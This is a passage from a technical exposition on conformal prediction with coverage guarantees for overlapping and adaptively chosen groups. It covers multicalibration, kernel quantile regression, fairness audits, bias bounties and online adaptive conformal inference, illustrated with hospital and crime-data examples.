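To prove that the procedure ends, Jung and colleagues track the pinball loss. At a 90% target, the loss is 0.9 times the amount by which a score exceeds its threshold, or 0.1 times the amount by which it falls below. The average loss is lowest when 90% of scores are at or below the threshold. The loss can't fall below zero, and each patch reduces the average loss by at least a fixed amount, provided that the scores don't bunch too tightly around one value. In their experiments, the procedure stopped after about 46 patches on the synthetic data and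 about 11 on the Californian census data.

Weighting by the share of cases makes the guarantee weaker for small groups. With a tolerance of 0.0001, the coverage gap can be up to 2 percentage points in a pair that holds a quarter of all cases, and up to 10 points in a pair that holds 1% of cases.

### Why finding a violated group is a learning problem

In step 2, the developer can check 20 groups one at a time, but not billions of trees. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore turn the search for the worst group into a prediction task, in which the developer trains a model to predict where the system will fail. For a 90% coverage target, the developer can label each calibration case +0.1 if its prediction set contains the true answer and −0.9 if it does not. These labels average zero in a group with exactly 90% coverage. In a group with lower coverage the average is negative, so a function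 that picks out that group also predicts misses better than chance.

Theorists call this task weak agnostic learning. If some function in the class correlates with the labels, the learner must return a function that also correlates with them, at least somewhat. The returned function may come from outside the class, since it can still improve the predictor. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that weak agnostic learning and multicalibration are about equally hard by showing that a fast algorithm for either can be turned into a fast algorithm for the other.

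Agnostic learning is computationally difficult. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are classes for which every algorithm's running time grows at least as fast as some power of the number of groups. In practice, a developer with a rich class will rely on a heuristic, and its failure to find a violated group does not prove that none exists.

Repeated searching also risks overfitting. Each patch changes which cases share a threshold level, so later queries to the data depend on the answers to earlier ones. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues protect against this by adding noise to the answers, a technique from differential privacy. Jung and colleagues use the calibration data without added noise and observe that a given number of patches can lead to only finitely many threshold functions. With enough data, coverage on the calibration set is close to true coverage for all of those functions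 at once.

### Fitting the threshold by quantile regression

If the developer can list the groups, a single optimization can replace the search. Quantile regression chooses the threshold function g from a class F by minimizing the average pinball loss. For a group family, F contains every function that assigns a number to each group and adds up the numbers for the groups a person belongs to. In the example with age and sex, the best fit is 9 for everyone, plus 9 for people over 65 and 0 for women, which matches the result of patching.

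The coverage guarantee follows from the fact that no small change can improve the best fit. Let S_i be the score of case i, and change the fitted threshold from g to g + t·f, where f is any function in F and t is tiny. For a case whose score is above its threshold, this reduces the loss by (1 − α)·t·f(X_i). For a case whose score is below, it adds α·t·f(X_i). At the minimum these effects cancel, so

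Σ f(X_i) · (1{S_i ≤ g(X_i)} − (1 − α)) = 0 for every f in F,

if we ignore scores that lie exactly on the threshold. This is the weighted coverage identity, applied to the calibration cases. Choosing f to be 1 for women and 0 for men gives coverage of exactly 1 − α among the women in the calibration set. The same class F thus determines how the threshold can vary and for which groups coverage must hold.

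But the equation applies only to the cases that the developer used to fit the threshold, and a flexible threshold partly fits random variation in those cases. Jung and colleagues apply the fitted function directly to new cases and show that, with enough data, coverage is close to the target with high probability. In simulations by Gibbs and colleagues, the coverage of this approach fell noticeably short of the target once the number of adjustable parameters reached a twentieth of the number of calibration cases.

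Gibbs and colleagues remove the problem by including the new case in the fit. Its answer is unknown, so they try each candidate.

1. For a new input x and a candidate answer y, the system computes the score s(x, y) and adds the pair to the calibration set as if y were the true answer.
2. It refits the threshold function over F on all n + 1 cases.
3. It includes y in the prediction set if the score is no larger than the refitted threshold at x.

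When y is the true answer, all n + 1 cases are exchangeable and the fit treats them alike, so each contributes equally, on average, to the sum over all the cases. That sum is zero, so the new case's expected contribution is also zero. If F contains only constants, the method reduces to split conformal prediction, which uses n + 1 in its rank for the same reason. Gibbs and colleagues prove that if one score qualifies, all smaller scores do too, so the system only has to find the largest qualifying score instead of refitting for every possible answer.

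For a class F with finitely many adjustable parameters, coverage is then at least 1 − α under every non-negative weight in F, whatever the distribution of the data. The groups can overlap, and the guarantee holds for all the weights at once. If the scores are continuous, coverage in a group g is at most

1 − α + |G| / ((n + 1) · P(X ∈ g)),

where |G| is the number of groups. With 20 groups and 10,000 calibration cases, coverage in a group that makes up a tenth of the population is between 90% and 92%. A randomized version of the method hits the target exactly. These figures are averages over calibration sets, whereas Jung and colleagues bound the error for the particular calibration set that the developer has.

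### Kernel classes and the shortfall they leave

A kernel class lets a developer seek coverage around every kind of input without listing groups. A kernel K(x, x′) measures how similar two inputs are, for example with a bell-shaped curve that equals 1 when they coincide and falls towards zero as they move apart. The class consists of weighted sums of such curves centred at different inputs, and the limits of these sums, so it has infinitely many dimensions. Without a penalty, quantile regression over this class could fit every score exactly, and the prediction set would contain every possible answer. Gibbs and colleagues therefore add a penalty equal to λ times a measure of how sharply the kernel part of the threshold bends. They also allow F to include a finite-dimensional part, which they don't penalize.

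The penalty changes the balance at the minimum. For weights in the unpenalized part, coverage still meets the target. Around any particular input x, with nearby cases weighted by the bump centred there, coverage is approximately

1 − α − 2λ · g_K(x) / (average of K(x, X_i) over the calibration cases),

where g_K is the kernel part of the fitted threshold. Where the data call for a higher threshold than the unpenalized part provides, g_K is positive, but the penalty stops it from rising far enough and coverage falls short. If λ is 1, g_K(x) is 0.01 and the average similarity is 0.4, then the shortfall is 0.02/0.4, or 5 percentage points. Everything in the formula comes from the fit itself, so a developer can estimate in advance where coverage will be too low and by how much.

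The estimate is useful because other methods aimed at local coverage don't provide one. Gibbs and colleagues compared their method with localized conformal prediction, which gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new one. The two methods had similar coverage in practice, but the localized one gave no estimate of how far its coverage deviated from the target.

### The Communities and Crime experiment

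Gibbs and colleagues tested the kernel method on a public dataset for predicting a community's rate of violent crime per head. They used nine features: population size, unemployment, median income, the percentages of Black, White, Hispanic and Asian residents, and the percentages of residents aged 12 to 21 and over 65. They imagined a user concerned mainly with unequal coverage across communities with different racial make-ups, with no particular views about age, unemployment or income, so the unpenalized part of F contained a constant and the four racial percentages. The kernel part used all nine features. The score was the absolute residual of a linear regression, and the target coverage was 90%. They repeated the experiment over 200 random splits into 650 training, 650 calibration and 694 test cases.

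Their method met the coverage target on average over all communities and also when they weighted communities by the percentage of residents in each of the four racial groups. Split conformal prediction met it only on the unweighted average. The weights ignore each community's population, so the weighted coverage is not the coverage for a randomly chosen Black or Asian resident.

They also looked at the communities in the top half, top 30% and top 10% for each racial percentage. F contained no indicators for these groups, so the theory gave no coverage guarantee for them, but coverage was better than with split conformal prediction in every case. A simple class can evidently improve coverage for groups that are not in it but are similar to those that are.

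The estimated shortfalls showed that the prediction sets would cover too little in older communities and too much in communities with high median incomes. Gibbs and colleagues checked the estimates against the test data at two points and found them highly accurate. But the bumps were wide. Each took in the equivalent of about 275 of the 694 test cases, so an estimate "around this input" described roughly two-fifths of the test data. The theory also requires the developer to fix λ in advance, whereas Gibbs and colleagues chose it by cross-validation on the calibration set, apparently without harming coverage.

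### Hidden attributes and groups that depend on the answer

All of these groups depend only on recorded inputs. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (Bairaktari, Wu and Wu, 2025) extends quantile regression to overlapping groups that can also depend on the true answer. The fitted threshold then varies with the candidate answer, and the system includes an answer if its score is no larger than the threshold for that answer. A moderator of online comments could ask for 90% coverage on toxic comments that mention religion, even though toxicity is the label the system is trying to predict.

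Membership can also be fractional, which helps when nobody records the attribute. Suppose a hospital does not know its patients' race but has a reliable model that estimates each patient's probability of belonging to each racial group from the input X and the outcome Y. A patient with a probability of 0.7 counts as seven-tenths of a member. X and Y determine whether the prediction set contains Y, apart from any deliberate randomness in the method. Replacing true membership with its probability therefore leaves the average coverage gap unchanged, so the guarantee applies to the real group.

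The probability has to take the outcome into account. If half of the patients with a given chart belong to the group, but most of those with surprising outcomes do, weighting everyone by 0.5 would miss that difference. The proof also assumes that the probabilities are correct, but in practice the developer has to estimate them from a sample that records the attribute.

In one experiment, Bairaktari and colleagues predicted incomes in up to 31 US states while hiding the state from the system at prediction time. Their method had the smallest average deviation from the target coverage, which stayed stable as they added states. But the gap between the best- and worst-covered states grew with the number of states for every method they tried. When they estimated state membership only from the model's prediction and the label, the prediction sets also grew as they added states.

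The other experiment used a language model, DistilBERT, to detect toxic comments on news articles. Each of the 16 groups combined one of eight demographic attributes that a comment might mention with one of two labels, toxic or not toxic. The paper's method came closest to the target coverage when the calibration set had more than 500 comments per group on average. With 250 per group, calibrating separately for each label did better, presumably because 16 overlapping groups were too many for so little data. A developer could group prompts in the same way, for example into medical and legal questions, provided there was a score for how badly an answer fits and a reliable label for the correct answer.

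Another restriction of these methods is that the score fixes the shape of the prediction set, and calibration can only make it larger or smaller. This matters when the answer has several parts. If a patient's systolic and diastolic pressure rise together, a tilted ellipse may fit better than a box, and the best tilt may differ between groups. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Shape-Adaptive Conditional Calibration for Conformal Prediction via Minimax Optimization*, let calibration adjust the shape as well. For each candidate rule for making prediction sets, they find the weight in F that exposes the largest coverage error, and then they choose the rule for which this largest error is smallest. With finitely many separate groups, the quantity to minimize is

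¼ × Σ (share of cases in the group) × (miss rate in the group − α)²,

which is close to what the patching algorithm tries to reduce. In the clinic with 80% easy and 20% hard cases, the sum is 0.8 × 0.075² + 0.2 × 0.30² = 0.0225, and four-fifths of it comes from the hard cases.

The attribute that defines the groups is needed only during calibration. Bao and colleagues show that when the system cannot see the attribute later, the remaining error is small if the inputs nearly reveal the attribute or if all groups need about the same threshold. If women need a threshold of 18 and men need 9, and nothing in the chart indicates sex, no single threshold gives both groups 90% coverage. The guarantee is also weaker than that of Gibbs and colleagues, since it bounds the average squared coverage error up to unspecified constants. For K overlapping groups, the method treats each pattern of memberships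 as a separate cell, so there can again be up to 2^K cells.

### The value judgement in the choice of F

A published list of groups lets an outsider see who is missing. A choice of kernel, penalty and unpenalized features also decides who gets protection, but a patients' association would hardly know what to object to. In the Communities and Crime experiment, racial composition went into the exact part of F and age went into the penalized part, and older communities got too little coverage. The kernel's width also affected who was protected. Two communities that differ only in their percentage of over-65s, by a quarter of the full range, still count as 78% similar, so the method penalizes sharp distinctions by age heavily.

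Gibbs and colleagues acknowledge that "a practitioner may reasonably disagree with our selections" and recommend basing the choice on knowledge of the features most important to the prediction task. This is sensible advice for accuracy, but the features that matter most for predicting crime or blood pressure may not identify the people whom a miss would hurt most. Bao and colleagues recommend group indicators when the attribute of interest has finitely many values and a kernel when it is continuous, but this advice applies only after somebody has chosen the attribute.

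A defender of the approach can reply that a rich enough class makes the choice harmless. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues point out that if the class contains all polynomial-size computations, every group that anyone could efficiently identify is protected.

The reply does settle some disputes. Suppose a hospital and a patients' association each draw up a dozen groups. The developer can satisfy both by putting all 24 indicators into F, and coverage will be at least the target in every group. With 10,000 calibration cases and continuous scores, coverage in a group with a tenth of the patients would exceed the target by at most 2.4 percentage points on average.

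This approach is much less convincing as a general answer. The function class F can only describe differences that appear in the recorded features. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that if the only recorded attribute is membership in the disadvantaged community, multicalibration does nothing for its qualified members, and that the data may reflect historical discrimination. Their guarantee also excludes groups below the minimum size.

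The amount of calibration data also limits the class. If an unpenalized class has more parameters than there are calibration cases, the prediction sets can include every possible answer. Well before that point, extra functions tend to make the sets larger, even when those functions are irrelevant to the outcome. The developer must therefore leave out or penalize some functions, which again means deciding whose coverage may fall short.

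Any limit on the computations also allows a new kind of gerrymandering. Suppose there are four independent, evenly split attributes, and coverage is 80% for patients who have an odd number of them and 100% for everyone else. Knowing any three of the attributes leaves the total equally likely to be odd or even. Every group that a tree of depth 3 can describe therefore has exactly 90% coverage, while half the patients face twice the promised miss rate. A tree of depth 4 can describe the undercovered group, but not the corresponding group built from five attributes. The example shows that a large class can still fail to detect undercoverage, though it is weak evidence about practice because real misses are unlikely to follow this pattern.

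The kernel method at least lets a developer disclose part of the choice in plain terms. A hospital could publish the features in the exact part of F, along with the estimated coverage for different kinds of patient, and patients with poor estimated coverage could ask for their feature to be moved into the exact part. Patients who are poorly covered because of something the hospital does not record would have no such evidence.

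## Letting the data or an outside auditor pick the groups

When a hospital moves a feature into the exact part of F because patients complained, it is choosing groups after seeing where the system fails. The argument for doing this deliberately is that the groups most in need of protection are the ones this particular model gets wrong, and nobody knows which those are before seeing its errors.

COMPAS is a tool that predicts whether defendants in the United States will reoffend. Early criticism focused on race, because the tool wrongly labelled African-American defendants high-risk more often than white ones. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, searched the combinations of race, sex and age group in the records of 6,781 defendants for groups with a false positive rate at least five percentage points above average. They flagged nearly every group of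 people under 25, a pattern that an audit of race alone would have missed.

Choosing the groups late can also reduce the amount of data needed. *Conformal Classification with Equalized Coverage for Adaptively Selected Groups* (Zhou and Sesia, 2024) argues that algorithmic bias typically affects a minority of the population, so ordinary prediction sets already come close to the target coverage in most groups. A developer who calibrates separately for every combination of attributes uses scarce cases on groups that don't need them.

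### Why the worst-looking group is misleading

Suppose a hospital checks 50 separate groups with 100 test cases each, and true coverage is exactly 90% in all of them. The observed coverage of a group then has a standard deviation of

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03,

or 3 percentage points. A group that someone named beforehand would show 83% or less only about 2% of the time. But with 50 groups, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 65%, and the worst group will typically look like about 83%. If the hospital raises that group's threshold, its members get larger prediction sets for no reason.

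The hospital can also miss a real problem by chance, because a group with true coverage of 85% will show 90% or more about one time in ten.

The simplest remedy is fresh data. If the hospital collects another 100 cases from the suspicious group and its true coverage is 90%, the newly measured coverage will probably be within a few points of 90%. When no new cases are available, the hospital can split the ones it has, using one half to find groups and the other to test them. With 50 cases per group instead of 100, the standard deviation of the measured coverage rises from 3 points to 4.2.

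Gibbs and colleagues are more relaxed about reusing data. They expect practitioners to look at the estimated coverage for different kinds of input and adjust the threshold function in response. They acknowledge that this departs from their theory, and no theorem supports it. Their practical advice is that small adjustments are probably acceptable if practitioners don't repeat the process so often that the threshold overfits to the observed misses.

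Another remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted chance of a false alarm by the number of groups. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5% across 50 groups, the hospital flags a group only if a result that low would occur less than 0.1% of the time if the group's true coverage were as promised. With 100 cases, this means observed coverage of 79% or lower. The hospital no longer flags the group at 83%, but the correction also makes real failures hard to detect. A group with true coverage of 80% has twice the promised miss rate, yet the hospital would flag it only 44% of the time.

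A developer can also use the same data to select a group and to calibrate, provided that swapping the new case with a calibration case never changes which group the rule selects. The ranking argument behind conformal prediction still works under this condition.

### Selecting an attribute for each new case

Zhou and Sesia use such a rule for classification. The developer supplies a list of attributes that might matter, such as age group and region, and the system selects at most one for each new case.

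1. The system takes a candidate label y and adds the new case to the calibration set as if y were its true label.
2. It leaves out each of the n + 1 cases in turn, calibrates on the others, and records whether the resulting prediction set misses the label of the case it left out.
3. For each attribute, it finds the group with the highest miss rate. It then picks the attribute whose worst group has the highest rate of all.
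4. It runs a one-sided t-test of whether that rate exceeds α. If the test finds no significant excess, the system selects no attribute for y.
5. It builds a prediction set from the calibration cases that share the new case's value of the selected attribute, or from all the calibration cases if it selected none.
6. After doing this for every candidate label, it returns all the answers that appear in any of these sets or in the ordinary marginal set. It reports an attribute as selected only if every candidate label led to the same one.

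If the cases are exchangeable, then

P(Y ∈ C(X) | the new case's value of the selected attribute) ≥ 1 − α.

This holds for any sample size. When y is the true label, steps 1 to 4 treat all n + 1 cases alike, so the selected attribute does not depend on which of them is new. The true label is unknown, so the system must combine the sets for all candidate labels. With enough data, combining them makes the final set only slightly larger, because one case hardly changes the miss rates and nearly all candidates lead to the same attribute.

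The guarantee applies only to the selected attribute and does not ensure that the rule selects well. When the system selects no attribute, the condition reduces to marginal coverage, so even a rule that never selected anything would satisfy it. The guarantee also holds if the t-test is inaccurate, so the test is a heuristic. How much protection people get therefore depends on how reliably steps 3 and 4 find the failing group, and the evidence on that is experimental.

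In one experiment, Zhou and Sesia compared four approaches on simulated patients with six possible diagnoses and three attributes: five age groups, four regions, and a "colour" that was blue for 10% of patients and grey for the rest. Blue patients were harder to diagnose. The target coverage was 90%, and the total sample ranged from 200 to 2,000 cases, half of them for calibration.

| Approach | Coverage for blue patients | Size of prediction sets |
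|---|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | Well below target | Smallest |
| Separate calibration for all 40 combinations | Highest | Too large to be informative, especially for blue patients |
| Union of the sets for each attribute separately | At or above target | Large when data are scarce |
| Selected attribute | Close to target, slightly below it in small samples | Not much larger than with one threshold |

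Separate calibration does poorly because some groups have too few cases. Even with 1,000 calibration cases, only about 100 are blue, and they are spread over 20 combinations of age and region. That leaves about five per combination, which is too few for a finite threshold, so most blue patients would get all six diagnoses.

The results were similar on a public dataset of nearly 13,000 nursery-school applications, where Zhou and Sesia treated five features as potentially sensitive. They made one category of parental occupation harder to predict by adding noise to its labels and removing 90% of its cases. In both experiments, they placed the problem in a single group that one attribute could identify. The method would do much worse on the earlier clinic example, where every miss fell on an older man or a younger woman, because neither age nor sex alone reveals the problem and the t-test would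 usually find nothing to correct. Zhou and Sesia describe an extension that can select several attributes, and they acknowledge that with small samples the method may not find the most relevant one.

### Groups learned from the inputs

That method still requires the developer to supply a list of attributes, but sometimes the relevant grouping is missing from the data the system will see. Gibbs and colleagues give an example with RxRx1, a public collection of microscope images of cells, where the task is to identify which of 1,339 genetic treatments the cells received. The images come from 51 laboratory experiments on four types of cell. Small differences in how the laboratory ran each experiment affect the images, so prediction quality is likely to vary between experiments. Calibrating separately for each experiment would not help with a new image that has no record of which experiment it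 came from.

They therefore learned the groups from the images. They used a neural network that other researchers had trained on 37 of the experiments. They set aside half of the images from the other 14 experiments for testing and divided the rest into two parts. They used the first part to fit a regression that predicts which experiment an image came from, based on the network's internal features. The predicted probabilities became the functions in F, so group membership is fractional. They used the second part to calibrate the threshold.

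The features were learned on different images from those used for calibration, so they count as fixed in advance and the guarantee for a finite class applies. The guarantee holds for averages weighted by these probabilities, and it implies coverage within a real experiment only if the regression can distinguish the experiments. The regression would have to represent an image from a new experiment as a mixture of the 14 it was fitted on.

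*SpeedCP* (Liu, Jung and colleagues, 2025) addresses data with many more features than cases, where distances between raw inputs carry little information. It compresses each input into a few numbers, called an embedding, and applies the kernel method of Gibbs and colleagues to the embedding. The developer does not need a separate dataset to learn the embedding, but must compute it in a way that treats the calibration inputs and the new input symmetrically.

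Principal component analysis, a common way to compute an embedding, finds the directions along which the inputs vary most. It satisfies the symmetry condition when run on all n + 1 inputs together or on separate data, but not when run only on the calibration inputs, because the embedding is then adapted to those inputs and not to the new one.

If the embedding sorts inputs into clusters and F contains an indicator for each cluster, the randomized version of the method has exactly the target coverage in every estimated cluster. This holds even if the embedding is poor, but the prediction sets may then be larger and the clusters may not match any real division among the cases.

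Liu and colleagues tested the method on three datasets of molecules with a 90% target. They took 64 numbers from the last layer of a neural network, reduced them to three, and measured coverage in six to eight regions of the resulting space. Coverage was close to 90% in every region, whereas a single threshold fell short in some. The average set sizes were similar to those from the single threshold, at 1.14 against 1.12 on one dataset, 0.90 against 1.00 on another, and 1.79 against 1.80 on the third.

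The benefit was smaller on brain scans, where the groups were the network's own predictions of "healthy" and "tumour". Coverage with a single threshold was already 88.8% and 90.3%, so there was little to correct. The correction changed these to 90.2% and 90.1%.

Liu and colleagues, like Gibbs and colleagues, found that tuning the kernel method on the calibration set did little harm to coverage, but they recommend using separate data when there is enough. Learned regions have no names, which is a practical drawback. A patient who hears that coverage is 90% in each of eight regions of an embedding can't tell which region they are in, or whether people with their illness are well covered.

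### Certifying and flagging many groups at once

An outside auditor without access to the model can use the method of Cherian and Candès, which requires only an audit trail. This is a record of the system's outputs and the true answers on cases held out from training. For coverage, each case counts as 1 if its prediction set contained the true answer and 0 if not, and the auditor compares each group's average with 0.9. The result describes the particular system the hospital is using, whereas the usual conformal guarantee averages over calibration sets.

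To certify groups, the auditor computes a lower bound on coverage for every group in a family, such that all the bounds hold simultaneously with 95% probability. Bonferroni bounds would be lower than necessary, because overlapping groups share cases and so their errors are correlated. Cherian and Candès account for the overlap with the bootstrap, which estimates sampling error by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data.

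1. The auditor draws n cases at random from the audit trail, with replacement.
2. For each group, the auditor calculates how far its coverage in the new sample exceeds its coverage in the original data. Dividing this gap by its typical size for a group of that size stops tiny groups, whose coverage fluctuates wildly, from dominating.
3. The auditor records the largest of these scaled gaps.
4. After repeating this several hundred times, the auditor takes the 95th percentile of the recorded values, t*.

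With the settings that Cherian and Candès recommend, the lower bound for any group above a chosen minimum size is

observed coverage − t* · σ / √(the group's share of cases),

where σ is the standard deviation of the 0s and 1s across all cases. A group a quarter of the size has twice the margin of error.

In a simulation with 4,000 cases and a single input between 0 and 5, the audit covered all 1,275 intervals whose endpoints were multiples of 0.1. With 95% confidence, no interval of length 1 had coverage below 80.2%, and none of length 2 had coverage below 83.0%. Since the bounds hold for all the intervals at once, the auditor can look at the results first and report the interval that looks worst without selection bias.

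Somebody still has to choose the family beforehand, and it must have a finite VC dimension. The family can be much larger than a list of named groups, since some infinite families meet this condition, including all intervals, all rectangles and many other families of simple shapes. An auditor who looks at the misses and then invents a group outside the family has no valid bound for that group.

Certifying the full target is much harder than ruling out large failures. In another simulation with a 90% target, Cherian and Candès tried to certify every interval whose true coverage was at least 90%. They certified only about 2% of these intervals with 100 audit cases and 6% with 1,600. A well-calibrated system is designed to reach 90% coverage and no more, so most groups have coverage too close to 90% for an auditor to prove whether they meet the target.

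A lower standard is more practical. With a Bonferroni correction for 50 groups, an auditor who has seen about 340 cases from a group with true coverage of 90% would have an even chance of certifying that its coverage is at least 85%. The bootstrap bounds are also only approximate in small samples. In the same simulation, the bounds should all have held at once in 90% of audits, but they did so in 81.5% of audits with 100 cases and 91% of audits with 1,600.

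Cherian and Candès accept weaker protection when flagging groups that fail, because they consider a false alarm less harmful than a false certificate. They limit the expected proportion of flags that are false. The auditor calculates a p-value for each group, which is the probability of seeing coverage at least this low if the group met the target, and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With 50 groups and a 10% limit, the auditor compares the smallest p-value with 0.2%, the next with 0.4%, and so on, and flags every group up to the last one whose p-value is within its threshold. If ten groups have p-values below 2%, the auditor flags all ten, whereas a Bonferroni correction might flag none.

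Their proof covers overlapping groups when every outcome is 0 or 1, the target is known in advance, and no group is vanishingly small. Coverage audits can meet all these conditions. For an infinite family of groups, they suggest splitting the audit trail in half, fitting a decision tree to one half to find candidate groups, and testing those groups on the other half.

*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses the same definition of a group's disparity and also flags groups whose disparity exceeds a chosen tolerance, but it changes the statistics. For certification, it checks whether confidence intervals for the disparities contain zero. This certificate is weaker than a lower bound, because an interval can contain zero simply because a lack of data makes it wide. For example, a group with 100 cases and observed coverage of 85% has an ordinary 95% interval of about 78% to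 92%, which includes a 90% target, so the group would pass.

Searching a large family of groups remains a computational problem even with statistical bounds. Kearns and colleagues prove that auditing a class of groups for equal treatment is equivalent to weak agnostic learning of that class. Auditors therefore face the same computational limit as developers who seek multicalibration.

### Bias bounties

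Software companies pay outsiders who find security flaws, and some researchers have proposed similar rewards for finding groups for which a model works badly. In 2021 Twitter held a week-long contest of this kind for its image-cropping algorithm, with written submissions and human judges. Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*, designed a version in which an algorithm checks each submission and repairs the model.

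Participants submit a pair (g, h), where g is a rule that picks out a group and h is a model that makes better predictions for it. The groups can be of any kind, and nobody has to list them in advance. Submissions must include a better model because some groups are impossible to predict well. For example, a participant might correctly report that a face-recognition system does badly on blurry images, but perhaps no model can do better.

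For a group g and a model h, the algorithm uses holdout data to multiply g's share of cases by the reduction in error that h achieves on g. It accepts the pair if this product is at least three-quarters of a chosen value ε. It then uses h for members of g and the old model for everyone else. With enough holdout data, each accepted pair reduces overall error by at least ε/2, so if error is measured between 0 and 1, at most 2/ε pairs can be accepted. The process ends when the model is nearly the best possible or nobody can show how to improve it.

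Thousands of people testing ideas on the same holdout data would normally cause severe overfitting. The algorithm prevents this by telling participants only whether it has accepted a pair. Since there can be few acceptances, participants learn little about the holdout data, and the required number of holdout cases grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions U:

n ≥ 65 · ln(2U/δ) / ε³,

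where δ is the permitted chance that the procedure fails. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 690,000 cases for 1,000 submissions and 1.14 million for a million submissions. Globus-Harris and colleagues emphasize the slow growth in U, but the dependence on ε is a serious limitation. At ε = 0.1, a group that makes up less than 7.5% of the holdout data can never qualify, even if the current model is always wrong about it and h is always right. Reducing ε to 0.01 would multiply the required data by 1,000. These are worst-case figures, and the paper mentions techniques that would lower them somewhat.

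Repairs can also interfere when groups overlap. If a new repair worsens predictions for a group that an earlier repair had helped, the algorithm returns that group to whichever previous version of the model had the lowest error on it. Error on a submitted group then never exceeds its lowest earlier level by more than ε divided by the group's share.

Groups that nobody has submitted have no such protection. In an experiment with Oregon census data, the error for Native Americans and Pacific Islanders rose considerably when the algorithm made repairs for young and middle-aged people, before anyone had submitted a repair for the Native group. This group had only 552 people in the dataset, about 110 of them in the test set, so some of the increase may be noise.

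Globus-Harris and colleagues also tried a simplified bounty with 83 students in 36 teams. Teams that combined their own judgement with automated search did better than teams that relied on automation alone, which supports inviting people with different knowledge to look for failures. One of the best teams reduced overall error from 28.0% to 16.7% with 15 repairs. The first two repairs, which gave men and women separate models, reduced it to 17.0%. The other 13 removed only 0.3 percentage points in total, and some of those small gains may be due to chance because the class did not use the protection against overfitting.

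### From prediction error to coverage

Globus-Harris and colleagues wrote their framework for prediction error. Unlike with error, a developer can always improve a group's coverage by giving its members larger prediction sets, though a better model could reach the same coverage with smaller sets. An auditor who shows that coverage is 70% on blurry images has therefore found something the developer can fix, even if no model could identify the faces. The auditor needs to submit only the group, so a patients' association with no expertise in machine learning can take part.

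A holdout test is still necessary, because people can cherry-pick misses as easily as errors. The framework also has the same limits when applied to coverage. It measures performance on the population that supplied the holdout data, so it can't detect that the hospital sampled a group badly. People also can't submit a group that the recorded features don't describe.

The proof that repairs make steady progress does not apply directly to coverage. When the goal is to reduce error, repairs for different groups need not conflict, because the best possible model has the lowest error on every group at once. Coverage has a fixed target, and a repair for one group can push another away from it. In the earlier example with age and sex, errors range up to 10 mmHg for younger patients and 20 mmHg for older ones, and everyone starts with a threshold of 16.

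| Repair | Coverage, over-65s | Coverage, women |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 90% |
| Set the threshold to 18 for over-65s | 90% | 95% |
| Set the threshold to 16 for women | 85% | 90% |
| Set the threshold to 18 for over-65s | 90% | 95% |

The developer could repeat the last two repairs forever. Responding only to complaints of under-coverage would stop the cycle, but thresholds could then only rise, and coverage for women would stay at 95%, with larger prediction sets than they need.

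A better solution is to judge repairs by the pinball loss, as the patching algorithm of Jung and colleagues does. The bounty framework allows any loss between 0 and 1, so a developer can rescale the conformity scores to that range and treat the score as the quantity to predict and the threshold as the prediction. Each accepted repair then reduces the overall loss, and the process must end. The test would reject the second repair in the table, because it makes the threshold worse for older women and doesn't change coverage for younger ones. It would accept a threshold of 9 for younger patients, which brings every group to 90% coverage.

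But a lower pinball loss does not guarantee that each group meets the coverage target. Coverage for women stays at 95% until somebody submits younger patients as a group. Repairing thresholds this way also replaces conformal prediction's exact finite-sample guarantee with approximate coverage on the submitted groups.

### A guarantee compared with a promise to repair

A hospital could promise its auditors 90% coverage on every group they might name, or it could promise to correct the coverage for each group they show to be below 90%.

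The hospital can guarantee coverage with useful prediction sets only if the groups are agreed in advance and all included in F. Members of those groups are then protected from the first day, without having to prove anything.

The promise to repair failing groups doesn't require agreeing on a family in advance. Anyone can submit a new group at any time, and holdout data will show whether the problem is real. But members of a failing group keep receiving bad prediction sets until somebody notices, collects enough cases and passes the test. Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 patients a month, and 1% of them belong to a group with 80% coverage instead of the promised 90%. Collecting 100 cases from this group takes ten months, during which about 20 of these patients get a set that misses the true answer, rather than 10. Even then, an audit of 50 groups with a Bonferroni correction would more likely than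 not fail to detect the problem.

A promise to repair therefore puts small groups at a disadvantage, along with groups that have no organization to collect evidence for them. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025), an overview of existing programmes, also reports the concern that companies running their own bounties have a conflict of interest and little incentive to use what they learn. Statistics can't settle whether auditors should have the power to compel repairs.

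The hospital could combine the two promises by guaranteeing coverage for a fixed list of groups that are too small or too vulnerable to wait for an audit, and fixing coverage for other groups as auditors find them. The fixes last only if future patients resemble those in the holdout data, which is not a safe assumption when the sequence of cases changes over time or somebody can manipulate it.

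## Events in a sequence that an adversary controls

Online conformal prediction does not assume that future cases resemble past ones. *Parameter-Free and Group Conditional Online Conformal Prediction* (Bharti, Pal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital where a flu season or a large transport accident changes which patients arrive. The prediction system handles cases one at a time, in rounds of three steps.

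1. An input appears, such as a new patient's chart.
2. The system sets a threshold and returns the resulting prediction set.
3. The true answer appears, and the system records a hit or a miss.

Coverage here is the share of rounds so far in which the prediction set contained the true answer. It is defined by counting because there may be no fixed population from which to define a probability. Theorists model the worst case as an adversary who knows the method, remembers every earlier round and chooses the next input and answer to make coverage fail. A guarantee that holds against this adversary also holds when flu seasons, accidents or people trying to game the system affect the sequence.

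### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès introduced adaptive conformal inference (ACI) in 2021. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, analyse a version with a single update rule:

q_{t+1} = q_t + η(e_t − α).

Here q_t is the threshold in round t, e_t is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, and η is the step size. With a 90% target and a step size of 1 mmHg, a miss raises the threshold by 0.9 mmHg and a hit lowers it by 0.1. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the threshold stays level in the long run only if a tenth of the rounds are misses.

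The proof needs no assumption about where the data come from, except that scores lie between 0 and some maximum B. Adding up the updates over T rounds gives

Σ(e_t − α) = (q_{T+1} − q₁)/η.

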